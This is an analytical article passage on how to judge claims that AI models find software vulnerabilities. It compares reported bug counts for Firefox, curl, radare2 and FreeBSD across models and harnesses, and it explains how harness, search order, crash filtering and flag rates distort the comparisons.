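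An outside tester who tried to repeat Anthropic's comparisons could reach the opposite result, because the public versions of its models have safeguards. Opus 4.8 reproduced more of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym than Opus 4.7 without safeguards (78.8% versus 73.1%), but fewer with them (1.0% versus 7.1%). Since Opus 5, Anthropic has allowed all users to search source code for vulnerabilities, although it still blocks work on exploits. Outside testers may therefore be able to repeat the lower steps of the ladder test and add a fuzzer to the comparison.

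## Firefox: 22 bugs with one model, 271 with the next

In the ladder test, the newer model, Mythos Preview, produced a little over twice as many crashes as Opus 4.6 in the same number of attempts. Better-known figures from Firefox suggest a far bigger gain, about twelvefold. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (April 2026) reports 22 security bugs found with Opus 4.6 and fixed in Firefox 148, and 271 found with an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed in Firefox 150. Press reports such as Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) presented the two numbers as a comparison of the models.

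Mozilla gave a fuller account in May in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. Its engineers credit two main causes, more capable models and much better techniques for using them, so the twelvefold figure combines the effects of both.

### What changed besides the model

Anthropic's researchers ran the first search. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks of work that began with the JavaScript engine and then moved to other parts of the browser. Mozilla ran the second search with its own system.

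| | Search with Opus 4.6 | Search with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Security bugs fixed | 22 | 271 |
| Release with the fixes | Firefox 148 | Firefox 150 |
| Who ran it | Anthropic | Mozilla |
| Harness | Anthropic's | Mozilla's, built on its fuzzing systems |
| Code searched | Nearly 6,000 C++ files, JavaScript engine first | Files and functions that Mozilla selected, total not published |
| Duration | Two weeks | Not published |
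| Cost of the search | Not published | Not published |

Mozilla built its harness after fixing the first bugs that Anthropic sent in February. Its engineers started small with Opus 4.6, watching the model work and adjusting the prompts and logic. They then spread the search over many virtual machines, each looking for bugs in one file, and connected it to the rest of their process, from removing duplicates to shipping fixes. Mythos Preview therefore started with a system that Mozilla had already tuned.

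Some of these differences may matter less than they appear. Anthropic's usual harness also runs many copies of a model at once and gives each its own file. Mozilla says its basic instruction stayed the same throughout: there is a bug in this part of the code, so find it and build a test that triggers it.

The type of bug also changed. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a process with restricted access to the rest of the computer. In its first experiments, Mozilla assumed an attacker had already taken over the sandboxed process and searched for ways the attacker could escape. Fuzzers are bad at finding such bugs, so many may have remained undiscovered. Anthropic describes no similar search with Opus 4.6, so that model's count may leave out bugs it was never asked to look for.

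Staff effort affects both totals because they count fixes, and engineers have to write, review and test each fix. Over 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. With fewer people, fixes for some of the 271 bugs would have missed the Firefox 150 release, lowering Mythos Preview's total even though it had found the same bugs.

The change in code version probably made bugs harder for Mythos Preview to find. By the time it searched Firefox, Mozilla had fixed bugs from Anthropic's search and had been using Opus 4.6 in its own harness. The bugs already fixed probably included some of the easiest for a Claude model to find. In any test on code that earlier AI tools have searched, a later model can therefore find fewer bugs and still be better.

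A more recent result is hard to compare for the same reason. In November 2026, OpenAI reported finding 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws with its model GPT-6 Cyber (The Hacker News, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws*, 2026). Mozilla rated them high severity (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says*, 2026). Mythos Preview's 271 included 180 with that rating, but this doesn't make it twice as good as GPT-6 Cyber. A different team ran OpenAI's search, after Mozilla had spent months using AI to find and fix flaws in the browser.

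### The 423 fixes of April 2026

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its April releases. It had announced 271 of them, and outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla says the other 111 split roughly into thirds, so three of the figures below are approximate.

| How the bug was found | Fixes in April |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
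| Other models in the same pipeline | about 37 |
| Other techniques, such as fuzzing | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |
| Total | 423 |

Mythos Preview accounts for about 308 of the fixes, eight times as many as the other models in the same pipeline. This comparison is better than 271 against 22 because the harness and the engineers were the same. But Mozilla does not say how many files each model searched or how much it spent on each. If Mozilla switched most of its machines to Mythos Preview as soon as it had access, that model would have accounted for far more fixes even if it was no better than the others.

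The table also counts bugs by when Mozilla shipped the fix, so a bug that Opus 4.6 found in early March and Mozilla fixed that month is missing from the April figures. Like V8's bug tracker, the table credits each bug to only one method. Some of Mythos Preview's 308 could therefore be bugs that Opus 4.6 would have found a week later or a fuzzer would have found eventually.

Fuzzing is also at a disadvantage in the table because years of earlier fuzzing had left fewer bugs for it to find. If a team stopped fuzzing because it produced fewer than 37 of 423 fixes, the kinds of bugs that fuzzers have been catching would soon return.

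The counts in the rows without Mozilla's AI pipeline are surprisingly high. Throughout 2025, Mozilla shipped roughly 20 to 30 security fixes a month from all sources. In April 2026, outside reports and techniques such as fuzzing accounted for about 78, or around three times as many. Mythos Preview in Mozilla's pipeline can't have found these bugs, so April differed from earlier months in more than the model Mozilla used. Outside researchers may have been using AI models of their own, and Mozilla was putting unusual effort into security fixes of every kind.

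The effect of the whole programme is easier to measure. According to a Mozilla figure reported by the Russian news site SecurityLab in October 2026, Mozilla had shipped over seven times as many security fixes since February as in the same period of 2025. This is a reasonable estimate of how much its output grew after it adopted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, built a pipeline around them and moved staff onto the work, but it can't show how much each change contributed.

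### Severity ratings and CVE counts

A twelvefold rise would mean little if most of the 271 bugs were trivial, but they were not. Mozilla rated them as follows:

| Rating | Bugs | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| High | 180 | Normal behaviour, such as visiting a web page, can trigger the bug |
| Moderate | 80 | Would be high, but the victim must take unusual and complex steps |
| Low | 11 | Annoying but far from harmful, such as a safe crash |

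Mozilla also has a critical rating, for bugs that would otherwise be high but are already public or in use by attackers. It rated 14 of the 22 bugs found with Opus 4.6 as high. The number of high-severity bugs rose about thirteenfold, from 14 to 180, so a change in the mix of severities does not explain the larger total.

A high rating does not mean that someone has shown how to attack Firefox users with the bug. Mozilla usually assigns it from the symptoms of a crash, such as AddressSanitizer reporting that the program used memory it had already released. It assumes that any such bug might be exploitable with enough effort and rarely builds an exploit to check. Even a working exploit for one bug usually leaves the attacker inside the sandbox. (The Firefox 147 test measured how well models write exploits, which is a separate skill.)

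Counting CVEs, entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, would put Opus 4.6 ahead of Mythos Preview, by 22 to three. Each of the 22 bugs found with Opus 4.6 received a separate CVE, but Mozilla grouped the bugs that its own staff found for Firefox 150 under three CVEs, which cover 154, 55 and 107 bugs. These add up to 316 rather than 271 because they include 45 bugs found by other models or methods.

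Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) report in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla has since started publishing a separate advisory for each memory-safety bug its staff find. They warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, since companies don't have to assign CVEs to bugs they find themselves. The jump in Firefox's CVEs during 2026 comes partly from this change in reporting.

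### What 112 out of 112 means

Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 bugs, including the 22 security bugs, and all 112 were confirmed as real. Carlini and colleagues credit this to AddressSanitizer, which they say perfectly separates real bugs from imagined ones.

The other 90 reports described real bugs that were not vulnerabilities. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) lists crashes and logic errors among them. The 112 reports therefore have a precision of 100% for bugs but only 20% for vulnerabilities. Mozilla had asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk, even crashes that might have nothing to do with security, so the 20% does not indicate poor judgement.

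Mozilla's *Hardening Firefox with Anthropic’s Red Team* says that some of the less serious bugs among the 90 were assertion failures, in which the program stops because a check written by its developers has failed. Fuzzers have traditionally found many bugs of this kind. Other bugs were logic errors of types that fuzzers had not uncovered. Mozilla does not say how many there were of each, so how much the model adds to fuzzing is unknown.

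A crash filter makes almost any model look precise. Suppose one model flags 150 possible bugs and another flags 5,000. For each model, 120 of these are real bugs, and the model writes a crashing test for 100 of them. Before the filter, the first model's precision is 80% and the second's is 2.4%. After it, each model submits 100 reports, all of them real. The second model has wasted far more computing time, but developers can't see that from the reports.

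High precision after a crash filter is still valuable. Mozilla had tried using GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to look for vulnerabilities by reading code, but false positives kept it from expanding the work. A harness that discards whatever it can't reproduce solves most of that problem, though a test can still crash the program in a way that no website could. Ben Asher and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Mozilla helped them learn which kinds of finding deserved a report, so the perfect score is partly due to that advice as well as to the sanitizer.

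The 112 confirmed reports provide no information about the bugs that Opus 4.6 missed. In the example, each model correctly suspected 20 bugs that the filter discarded because the model couldn't write a test for them. There may be many more bugs that neither model suspected, and others that never cause a crash. A stricter filter raises precision and lowers recall, but only the precision appears in the results. Mozilla has published no precision figure for the reports behind the 271 bugs.

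### How much of the gain came from the model

Mozilla's engineers are in a good position to judge whether Mythos Preview was better, because they used both models in the same pipeline. They report that upgrading the model improves the whole pipeline, which gets better at finding possible bugs, building tests that demonstrate them, and explaining their causes and effects.

Improvements at successive stages multiply. Suppose a browser has 400 bugs. The old model flags 80 of them as possible bugs and writes a working test for a quarter of those, so it reports 20. The new model flags 160 and writes a working test for three quarters, so it reports 120. It flags twice as many bugs but reports six times as many. A large gain in Firefox is therefore compatible with the smaller gain in the ladder test, especially if tests are harder to write for a browser than for a typical open-source library.

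The timing also suggests that the newer model had a real effect. Mozilla shipped 60 to 70 security fixes a month in February and March, when it was working with Opus 4.6, and 423 in April. But Mozilla was still building the pipeline for part of that time, and fixes can ship weeks after someone finds the bug. Mozilla doesn't say how many bugs Opus 4.6 found in the finished pipeline.

That number is the one needed to separate the model from everything else. Let *x* be the number of bugs that Opus 4.6 would have found if Mozilla had used it in place of Mythos Preview for the Firefox 150 search. Then:

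271 ÷ 22 = (*x* ÷ 22) × (271 ÷ *x*)

The first factor on the right is the change due to the harness, scope, effort and code version, and the second is the change due to the model. The values of *x* below are invented, but all fit the published totals.

| If Opus 4.6 would have found | Change due to everything else | Gain due to the model |
|---|---|---|
| 11 bugs | 0.5 times | 25 times |
| 22 bugs | 1 time | 12 times |
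| 68 bugs | 3 times | 4 times |
| 135 bugs | 6 times | 2 times |

The first row could be true if the earlier fixes had removed most of the bugs Opus 4.6 could find. The last row would match the ladder test. Mozilla's remarks about upgrades make it unlikely that the model contributed nothing, but they don't show whether the gain was twofold or 12-fold.

Mozilla could test how much of the increase came from the model by running its pipeline twice on the same snapshot of Firefox, once with Opus 4.6 and once with Mythos Preview. Both models would get the same list of files, the same prompts and the same budget, so the cheaper model could make more attempts. Mozilla's engineers would then confirm and rate the bugs without knowing which model had found them. They could fix bugs in the live browser while both models continued to search the snapshot, so the experiment would not leave users exposed.

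Mozilla describes swapping models in its pipeline as trivial, so comparing the models there would mainly take computing time and work to check the results. Because Mozilla first tuned the pipeline with Opus 4.6, any bias in the prompts would probably favour the older model. Running both models in Anthropic's simpler harness as well would show how much Mozilla's engineering added, and whether it helped one model more than the other.

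## curl and radare2: new models on code that earlier AI tools had searched

In May 2026, a few weeks after Mozilla announced its 271 fixes, Mythos Preview searched curl and found one vulnerability. curl is a program and library for transferring data over the internet. It has only about 176,000 lines of C but more than 20 billion installations. Its developers had checked it for years with static analysers and fuzzers, and more recently with several AI tools as well.

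### The scan of May 2026

AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI's Codex Security had done most of the earlier AI searching. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, estimated that these tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, and probably to a dozen or more published vulnerabilities.

Stenberg never had direct access to Mythos Preview, but someone with access ran it on curl and sent the project a report listing five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team agreed that one of the five was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Three were false positives, because they described limitations that curl's documentation already mentions. The fifth was a bug but not a vulnerability. The report also described about 20 bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among those.

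Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found bugs to a higher or more advanced degree than the earlier AI tools, and called the hype around it primarily marketing. He allowed that the model might be slightly better, and that the first tools to search the code had more and easier bugs to find.

He also considers AI analysers in general significantly better than traditional static analysers at finding security flaws. For example, they can detect code that does not match the comment beside it or departs from the protocol it is supposed to follow. The evidence for this view is stronger, because the AI tools found hundreds of bugs after years of static analysis.

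The scan was a limited test of the model. Several copies of the model read files in parallel, and the model then checked each suspected bug by rereading the source, whereas Anthropic's usual harness also runs the program to test each one. Stenberg did not know what the scan had cost, so nobody can compare its budget with those of the earlier searches.

### ZeroPath's 170 issues against one

Stenberg published his account on May 11. The same day, ZeroPath announced that its product had outperformed Mythos. In *ZeroPath Outperforms Mythos In Real World Test*, Walker (2026) compares the one vulnerability with nearly 170 issues that curl had fixed after Joshua Rogers, a security researcher, searched its code in late 2025.

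The two numbers are not directly comparable, because the 170 includes issues of all kinds. The matching figure for Mythos Preview is about 20. Rogers also used AI scanners other than ZeroPath, and Walker does not say how many of the issues ZeroPath found.

Some of the success of both products on curl may also be due to Rogers, who ran the tools. He now works for AISLE, and by September 2026 he was the fourth most frequent author of changes to curl that year, according to Stenberg's weekly email of September 25.

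Walker, who writes for the company that sells ZeroPath, concedes that Mythos is probably substantially better at finding vulnerabilities, but argues that the harness matters more than the model. That may be true, but testing it would require running both models in both harnesses. ZeroPath also searched curl first, which would have given it a large advantage even with everything else equal.

### Why the second tool finds less

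Suppose a program has 60 easy bugs and 40 hard ones, and two equally good tools each find 90% of the easy bugs and 10% of the hard ones. The first tool finds 58 bugs, and the developers fix them. The second tool then finds about nine of the remaining 42 bugs, because only six of those are easy. Someone who compared the totals would think the first tool was about six times as good.

Even a better tool would look worse if it searched the code second. The right-hand column below shows such a tool, which finds all the easy bugs and 30% of the hard ones.

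| Bugs found | Second tool equally good | Second tool better |
|---|---|---|
| By the first tool, in the original code | 58 | 58 |
| By the second tool, if it had searched the original code | 58 | 72 |
| By the second tool, after the first tool's bugs are fixed | 9 | 17 |

The bottom row shows the second tool's marginal gain on this code, not which tool is better.

To find out which tool is better, testers can run both on the code as it was before either searched it. In the example, the tools would then find 58 bugs each if they were equally good, or 58 and 72 if one were better. This would be easy for curl, because its old versions are public and its vulnerability records list the versions that each flaw affects. A reader suggested running Mythos on an older version to make this comparison, but Stenberg replied that he would leave such comparisons to someone else, since he mostly cares about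 improving curl. The old version should be recent enough that its bugs became public only after the models were trained, because a newer model may otherwise have been trained on the fixes.

Another solution is to reverse the order on matched code. Testers choose two programs of similar size, age and history, and let a different tool go first on each. Medical researchers do something similar in crossover trials, in which half the patients take one drug first and the other half start with the other drug. If both programs have 60 easy bugs and 40 hard ones, and the newer tool is the better one from the table above, the results are:

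| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First search | Older tool finds 58 | Newer tool finds 72 |
| Second search, after fixes | Newer tool finds 17 | Older tool finds 3 |

The newer tool does better in both positions, by 72 to 58 when it goes first and by 17 to 3 when it goes second. Two equally good tools would have tied at 58 when going first and at 9 when going second. This design works on current code, which avoids the problem of remembered fixes. But no two real programs contain the same bugs, so a reliable test would need many pairs of programs.

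### How many vulnerabilities were left in May

Later releases of curl show that the earlier tools had left many vulnerabilities for Mythos Preview to find. On October 7, Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that curl 8.23.0 would fix 22 vulnerabilities. By the release a week later, the number had risen to 24, a record for the project.

AI tools found most of the 24 curl vulnerabilities. AISLE reports that it found 18 of them in an audit Stenberg requested. Anthropic found the most serious one, the first curl had rated high since 2023, as Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of November 14, 2026. curl's official records credit another to Anthropic and a finder listed as "Luna with Claude". Others found the remaining four or so.

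Most of the 24 were already in the code when Mythos Preview searched it. Stenberg also maintains three older versions of curl. The newest of these, 8.20.0, was released on April 29, a week before the scan. According to his email of October 16, 2026, fixing the new vulnerabilities in these three versions took 55 patches, so at least one version needed 19 or more. If each patch fixed one vulnerability, at least 19 of the 24 were in curl by the end of April.

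Stenberg's email of August 23, 2026 shows that the April version had 21 other vulnerabilities that the project had confirmed by August. That makes at least 40 in total, and the Mythos scan had reported one of these as a vulnerability. Its recall was therefore about 2.5%, although some of the 20 or so ordinary bugs it reported may have been among the 40.

The order effect therefore explains only part of the low count in May. Earlier tools had removed many of the easier bugs, and the remaining vulnerabilities may have been harder to find, but other searches found at least 39 of them within six months. A more thorough search with Mythos Preview would probably have found more of them.

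The later searches also involved far more work than one scan. In a post about an earlier curl release, AISLE (2026) says Stenberg's account of the Mythos scan set off a wave of research on curl. Part of the autumn total may also have been a backlog from July, when curl accepted no vulnerability reports so that its developers could rest.

curl's own developers had not expected so many. In late May they estimated that they might publish 55 vulnerabilities in 2026, according to Stenberg's email of September 18, 2026. They had published 69 by mid-October, and his email of December 5, 2026 mentions another 19 due the following week.

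### "Six to zero" in August

On August 24, Stenberg posted that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that Codex Security's list was empty. AISLE then ran its own system and sent 29 reports. One was a false positive, and curl published six of the others as vulnerabilities, all of low severity.

*AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) describes this as a six-to-zero result. Fort, who works for AISLE, argues that specialised systems can outperform those of the leading AI companies. AISLE also uses tests of small models to argue this. Fort points out that Stenberg had published the result of zero before AISLE started, so AISLE could not have picked a weak baseline afterwards.

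That is a strength, but the zero is not a fair score for the other tools, because curl's developers had already dealt with what Mythos and Codex Security had reported. Any tool will eventually find nothing if people keep fixing everything it reports and then run it again in the same way. AISLE had searched curl before too, but it had been improving its system. The result shows that AISLE's latest version added six vulnerabilities to what the other tools had found. To find out which tool is better, someone would also have to run AISLE on a version of curl that still contained the bugs Mythos and Codex Security had found.

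By early October, Anthropic had reported the high-severity vulnerability, and in November it reported 45 more suspected vulnerabilities. Mythos's failure to find more in August therefore did not mean that curl was free of bugs an Anthropic model could find, although Anthropic may have used a newer model, a better harness or more computing time for the later searches.

### The same scanner on curl and radare2

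The 45 reports came from OSS Scanner, a service that Anthropic launched in October 2026 to scan open-source projects for free. It also scanned radare2, a toolkit for examining compiled programs, whose main maintainer writes under the name pancake. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) and *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describe the results.

| | curl | radare2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 176,000 | Over 1 million |
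| AI tools used earlier | AISLE, ZeroPath, Codex Security, Mythos | OpenAI's Daybreak |
| Reports | 45 suspected vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs | 372 |
| Reports of real faults | 41 of the 45 | All 372, as far as pancake could tell |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 5 of the 45 | No separate count |

On radare2, too, OSS Scanner ran after another AI tool. pancake had early access to Daybreak, which also uses AI to look for security bugs, and had fixed everything it found early in the year. Before that, radare2 had been through years of static analysis and fuzzing. The 372 reports are therefore a large addition to what earlier tools had found, and show that a second AI tool can still find a lot.

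The radare2 results are weaker evidence that Mythos is better than Daybreak. pancake concludes that Mythos found far more, but gives no total for Daybreak. The two searches were months apart, and the code may have changed in between. pancake also gives much of the credit to Anthropic's harness, which runs radare2 with AddressSanitizer to verify its findings. A prompt that pancake had written with GPT-6.1 may have helped too. It is also uncertain which model was used, because pancake calls it Mythos, while Stenberg believes that Anthropic does not officially say which model the service uses.

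The difference between 372 reports and 45 comes largely from the size of the projects. OSS Scanner produced at most 37 reports per 100,000 lines of radare2. On curl it produced 26 suspected vulnerabilities per 100,000 lines, or 39 reports including ordinary bugs. It therefore reported problems at roughly the same rate in curl, which several AI tools had already searched, as in radare2, for which pancake mentions only one earlier AI search.

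The problems in curl were mostly minor, however. OSS Scanner rated 44 of the 45 as low severity, and curl's team decided that 36 (80%) were ordinary bugs. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the vulnerability reports sent to curl had turned out to be ordinary bugs. Stenberg found that OSS Scanner's reports were of high quality but classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too often.

Part of that rise comes from a change in curl's standards. The project had recently begun to reject unlikely problems that it used to publish as low-severity vulnerabilities. It might have confirmed more than five in November under the rules it used in May, so even two scans of the same project are hard to compare by the number confirmed.

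Precision also depends on whether a report must describe a vulnerability or just a real fault, as with Anthropic's 112 reports on Firefox. For radare2, pancake tested only for real faults. By that standard, 91% of OSS Scanner's suspected vulnerabilities in curl were correct, compared with 11% if the curl project had to accept them as vulnerabilities. The scanner may therefore have performed similarly on curl and radare2.

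One of the four wrong reports on curl had the problem backwards, and its proposed fix, if applied, would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. pancake found the radare2 reports accurate but often had to rework the proposed fixes, because they treated a symptom, ignored a design decision or left similar bugs nearby unfixed.

Those similar bugs show that OSS Scanner had not found everything in radare2 either. pancake used agents running Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Astra and a DeepSeek model to search for the same mistakes elsewhere, and following up one report could uncover four more bugs. The 372 reports grew to about 1,500 findings, including duplicates and problems that would require a broader redesign. Each of Anthropic's reports gave these agents an example of what to look for, an advantage that a second tool usually lacks.

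## Small models on the bugs Mythos made famous

Finding a known bug is also easier for an AI tool if a tester shows it the code that contains the bug. Within days of Anthropic announcing Mythos Preview in April 2026, Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported a test of this kind on two of the bugs that Anthropic had used to demonstrate the model. Fort gave the vulnerable code to eight other models, most of them small and cheap, and all eight detected the first bug, which was in the FreeBSD operating system. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, is a free OpenAI model that uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) at a time. Fort founded AISLE, a company that sells a vulnerability-finding system that does not depend on Mythos.

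### What the models saw

The FreeBSD bug is 17 years old and lies in code that authenticates requests to a file server. A function copies part of an incoming message into a 128-byte space without checking that it fits.

Fort's prompt included this function, so the models did not have to find it. The prompt did not state that there was a bug, but it supplied the facts a model needed to recognise one: that the function handles requests from the network, which fields come from the incoming message, and that a limit of 400 bytes is set elsewhere in the code. In a Hacker News discussion with johnfn, another user noted that the prompt included only 27 lines of a 60-line function. Each model answered once, without tools.

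The second bug, in OpenBSD's handling of network connections, is 27 years old and much subtler. To explain it fully, a model has to connect a missing check with how the code compares numbers that wrap round after reaching their maximum. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?*, a security tester's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that Fort's prompt told the models to consider this wraparound. Even with the hint, only GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole bug, though Kimi K2 came close. Qwen3 32B, which had been right about FreeBSD, classified the OpenBSD code as secure.

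### The same function after the fix

FreeBSD fixed its bug on March 26, 2026 with a change that added nine lines and removed one. After Fort published the results, Chase Brower pointed out on X that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability in the fixed function. Fort then ran six of the models three times on each of the vulnerable and fixed versions.

| Model | Detected the bug in the vulnerable version | Still claimed a bug in the fixed version |
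|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

A commenter on *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a LessWrong post, cited the 12 false alarms as a sign that the models were terrible at recognising safe code. The false alarms make the original result much less impressive. A program that always answered "vulnerable" would also have scored 18 out of 18 on the vulnerable version, and three of the six models gave that answer every time on both versions. Only GPT-OSS-120b told the two versions apart every time.

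However, all 18 runs used the same fixed function, so two thirds is not a reliable estimate of how often these models raise false alarms on other code. The most common mistake was to argue that the message length could be negative and so slip past the new check. FreeBSD declares the length as a type that can't be negative, but in a different file, which a model with access to the rest of the code could have checked. Isolating the function may have made the fix harder to recognise, and it may also have made the original bug easier to spot.

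Several benchmarks now pair vulnerable functions with their fixed versions. A model gets a pair right if it flags the first and clears the second. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) warns that such scores depend heavily on how readily a model flags code. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. If a model can't tell the versions apart and flags a share *f* of all functions at random, it gets this share of pairs right:

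*f* × (1 − *f*)

A model with no skill would get 25% of pairs right if it flagged half of all functions, 9% if it flagged 90%, and none if it flagged everything. Testers therefore need to report how often a model flags each version as well as how many pairs it gets right.

Fort's control did not include Mythos Preview, so it can't answer the question that Schneier and Lie raised in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* about that model's false alarms. (Schneier advises AISLE, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post.)

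### The case for the system over the model

Fort concludes that the system around a model matters more than the model. The false alarms do not refute this, because a good system would include a step to remove them.

The main argument is that finding bugs is a search problem. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort compares it to looking for lost keys in an enormous building, where a hundred competent people can check every room instead of relying on one genius to guess the right one. If a small model can recognise a bug when shown the right function, a harness can show it every function in turn, which is affordable because the model is cheap. Anthropic's harness for Mythos Preview also divides the work, in its case by file.

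Fort also found that no model was best at everything. One test used a short Java snippet that looks vulnerable to SQL injection but is safe. GPT-OSS-20b judged it correctly, while GPT-OSS-120b and most of the larger commercial models got it wrong. This result is weak evidence about models in general because it comes from one snippet from a well-known benchmark.

AISLE's record is more persuasive. Fort reports that the company found 20 of the 23 vulnerabilities disclosed in three releases of OpenSSL between September 2025 and April 2026. The April release credited AISLE with five vulnerabilities. It also credited Anthropic with one of those five, which AISLE had reported 63 days earlier. This shows that a skilled team can find important bugs without Mythos, but not that small models are enough, because AISLE has used a range of models, including Anthropic's, and does not say which model found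 which bug. The two companies may also have put very different amounts of effort into OpenSSL.

Critics reply that judging an isolated function is a different task from finding it. In johnfn's analogy, Mythos Preview searched a whole continent for gold, while Fort led the small models to one acre and asked whether there was any gold there. johnfn predicted that a small model searching all of FreeBSD would find the bug but also report so much nonsense that the discovery wouldn't matter.

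### From one function to a whole file

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much isolating the function helps. Semgrep ran each of five models eight times on the whole file containing each bug and eight times on the vulnerable function alone. The table shows how often each model named the right FreeBSD function as its main finding.

| Model | Whole file | Function alone |
|---|---|---|
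| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 of 8 | 3 or 4 of 8 |

Semgrep's results for DeepSeek are inconsistent. Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function in seven of its eight whole-file runs, but only after reporting a different bug.

Semgrep said that no model had found either bug without extremely revealing hints, and the Effective Altruism Forum post repeats that the models mostly failed even when shown the function. The table does not support this for FreeBSD. No run got full marks, but full marks required details such as the 400-byte limit. That limit comes from another part of FreeBSD, and Fort's prompt had supplied it.

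On the OpenBSD bug, the models named the right function as their main finding in one of 40 runs when given the whole file, and in about 30 of 40 when given only the function. Only four of the 40 function-only answers covered all three parts of the explanation. The part they usually missed appears to be the wraparound mentioned in Fort's prompt.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, found a similar difficulty with six bugs linked to Mythos Preview, including these two. The researchers, from University College London, gave each model the right file and tools for reading code, but no hints. GPT-5.5 found the target bug in 5 of 18 attempts. Kimi K2 found none in 18 and missed the FreeBSD bug all three times, although it had spotted it every time in Fort's tests. A model that reported a different real bug got no credit for it, so the scores understate how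 many real bugs the models found. (They also list one success in 18 for Claude Opus 4.7, but the model identifier they give appears to be that of the much older Opus 4.)

These tests show that bugs are much harder to find in a whole file than in a single function, but a harness can divide a file without any information about where the bug is. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes such a harness, in which the model splits the file into parts (42 for the FreeBSD file) and a separate agent examines each part. With this setup, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD bug in three out of three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD bug every time, but GPT-5.4 never did.

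This supports Fort's view that a system can do the narrowing, though neither of these models is small. Vidoc sells security software, and it does not say how many false alarms came from the other 41 parts. If even one agent in ten raised a false alarm, there would be about four false reports for each real one.

### From one file to a kernel

Fort went on to build a scanner that uses small models on whole codebases, and described it in *System Over Model*. It handles each file separately, in three steps:

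1. A model writes a short briefing on the file, including where outside data enters.
2. A second request asks for bugs, with examples of common types.
3. Models review each suspected bug several times, searching the rest of the code for evidence, and decide whether to keep it.

The scanner never runs the program. Fort tested it on the entire FreeBSD file with six models, three times each. The scanner detected the bug in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in one of 18 runs on the fixed version.

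Three of these models were also in the earlier control. Their detections fell from nine out of nine to six, but their false alarms fell from four out of nine to one. GPT-OSS-20b, which had been wrong about the fixed function every time, was now right every time. This is the best evidence for Fort's thesis, because it comes from changing the system while keeping the same model.

The test has two weaknesses. It counted only false claims about this particular bug, so the scanner could have reported any number of other imaginary bugs in the same file. The prompt also lists common programming mistakes, including the kind behind the FreeBSD bug. Fort reports no success with the scanner on the OpenBSD bug, which takes several steps of reasoning to find.

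Fort then ran the scanner with GPT-5.4 Nano, OpenAI's cheapest model at the time, on the FreeBSD kernel, which has about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines of code. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's own review. With help from coding assistants, Fort checked the 30 to 40 ranked highest and reported several bugs. A FreeBSD developer confirmed one, and the security team began investigating another that was about 26 years old. Since these bugs were previously unknown, nobody could have told the model where to look.

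All of Fort's scans and tests cost less than $100 in model fees, not counting the time spent checking findings. Fort does not say how many of the 30 to 40 findings were real, so the scanner's precision is unknown.

clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* gives a better idea of the precision. clearbluejar, a security researcher who teaches a course on this kind of work, ran Fort's scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files with two models that anyone can download.

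| | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected bugs before review | 157 | 173 |
| Findings that passed review | 30 | 21 |
| Known bug among them | No | No |
| Known bug found when part of the scan was repeated | 17 of 17 | 11 of 14 |
| Findings left after an extra filter | 5 | 4 |

Gemma missed the bug in the first run because it imagined a check that the code does not contain. It found the bug in all 17 repeats, so a tester who stopped after one run would have badly underestimated it. (The repeats covered only the scan of one file for Gemma and only the review step for GPT-OSS-20b, so they do not give the success rate of the whole process.)

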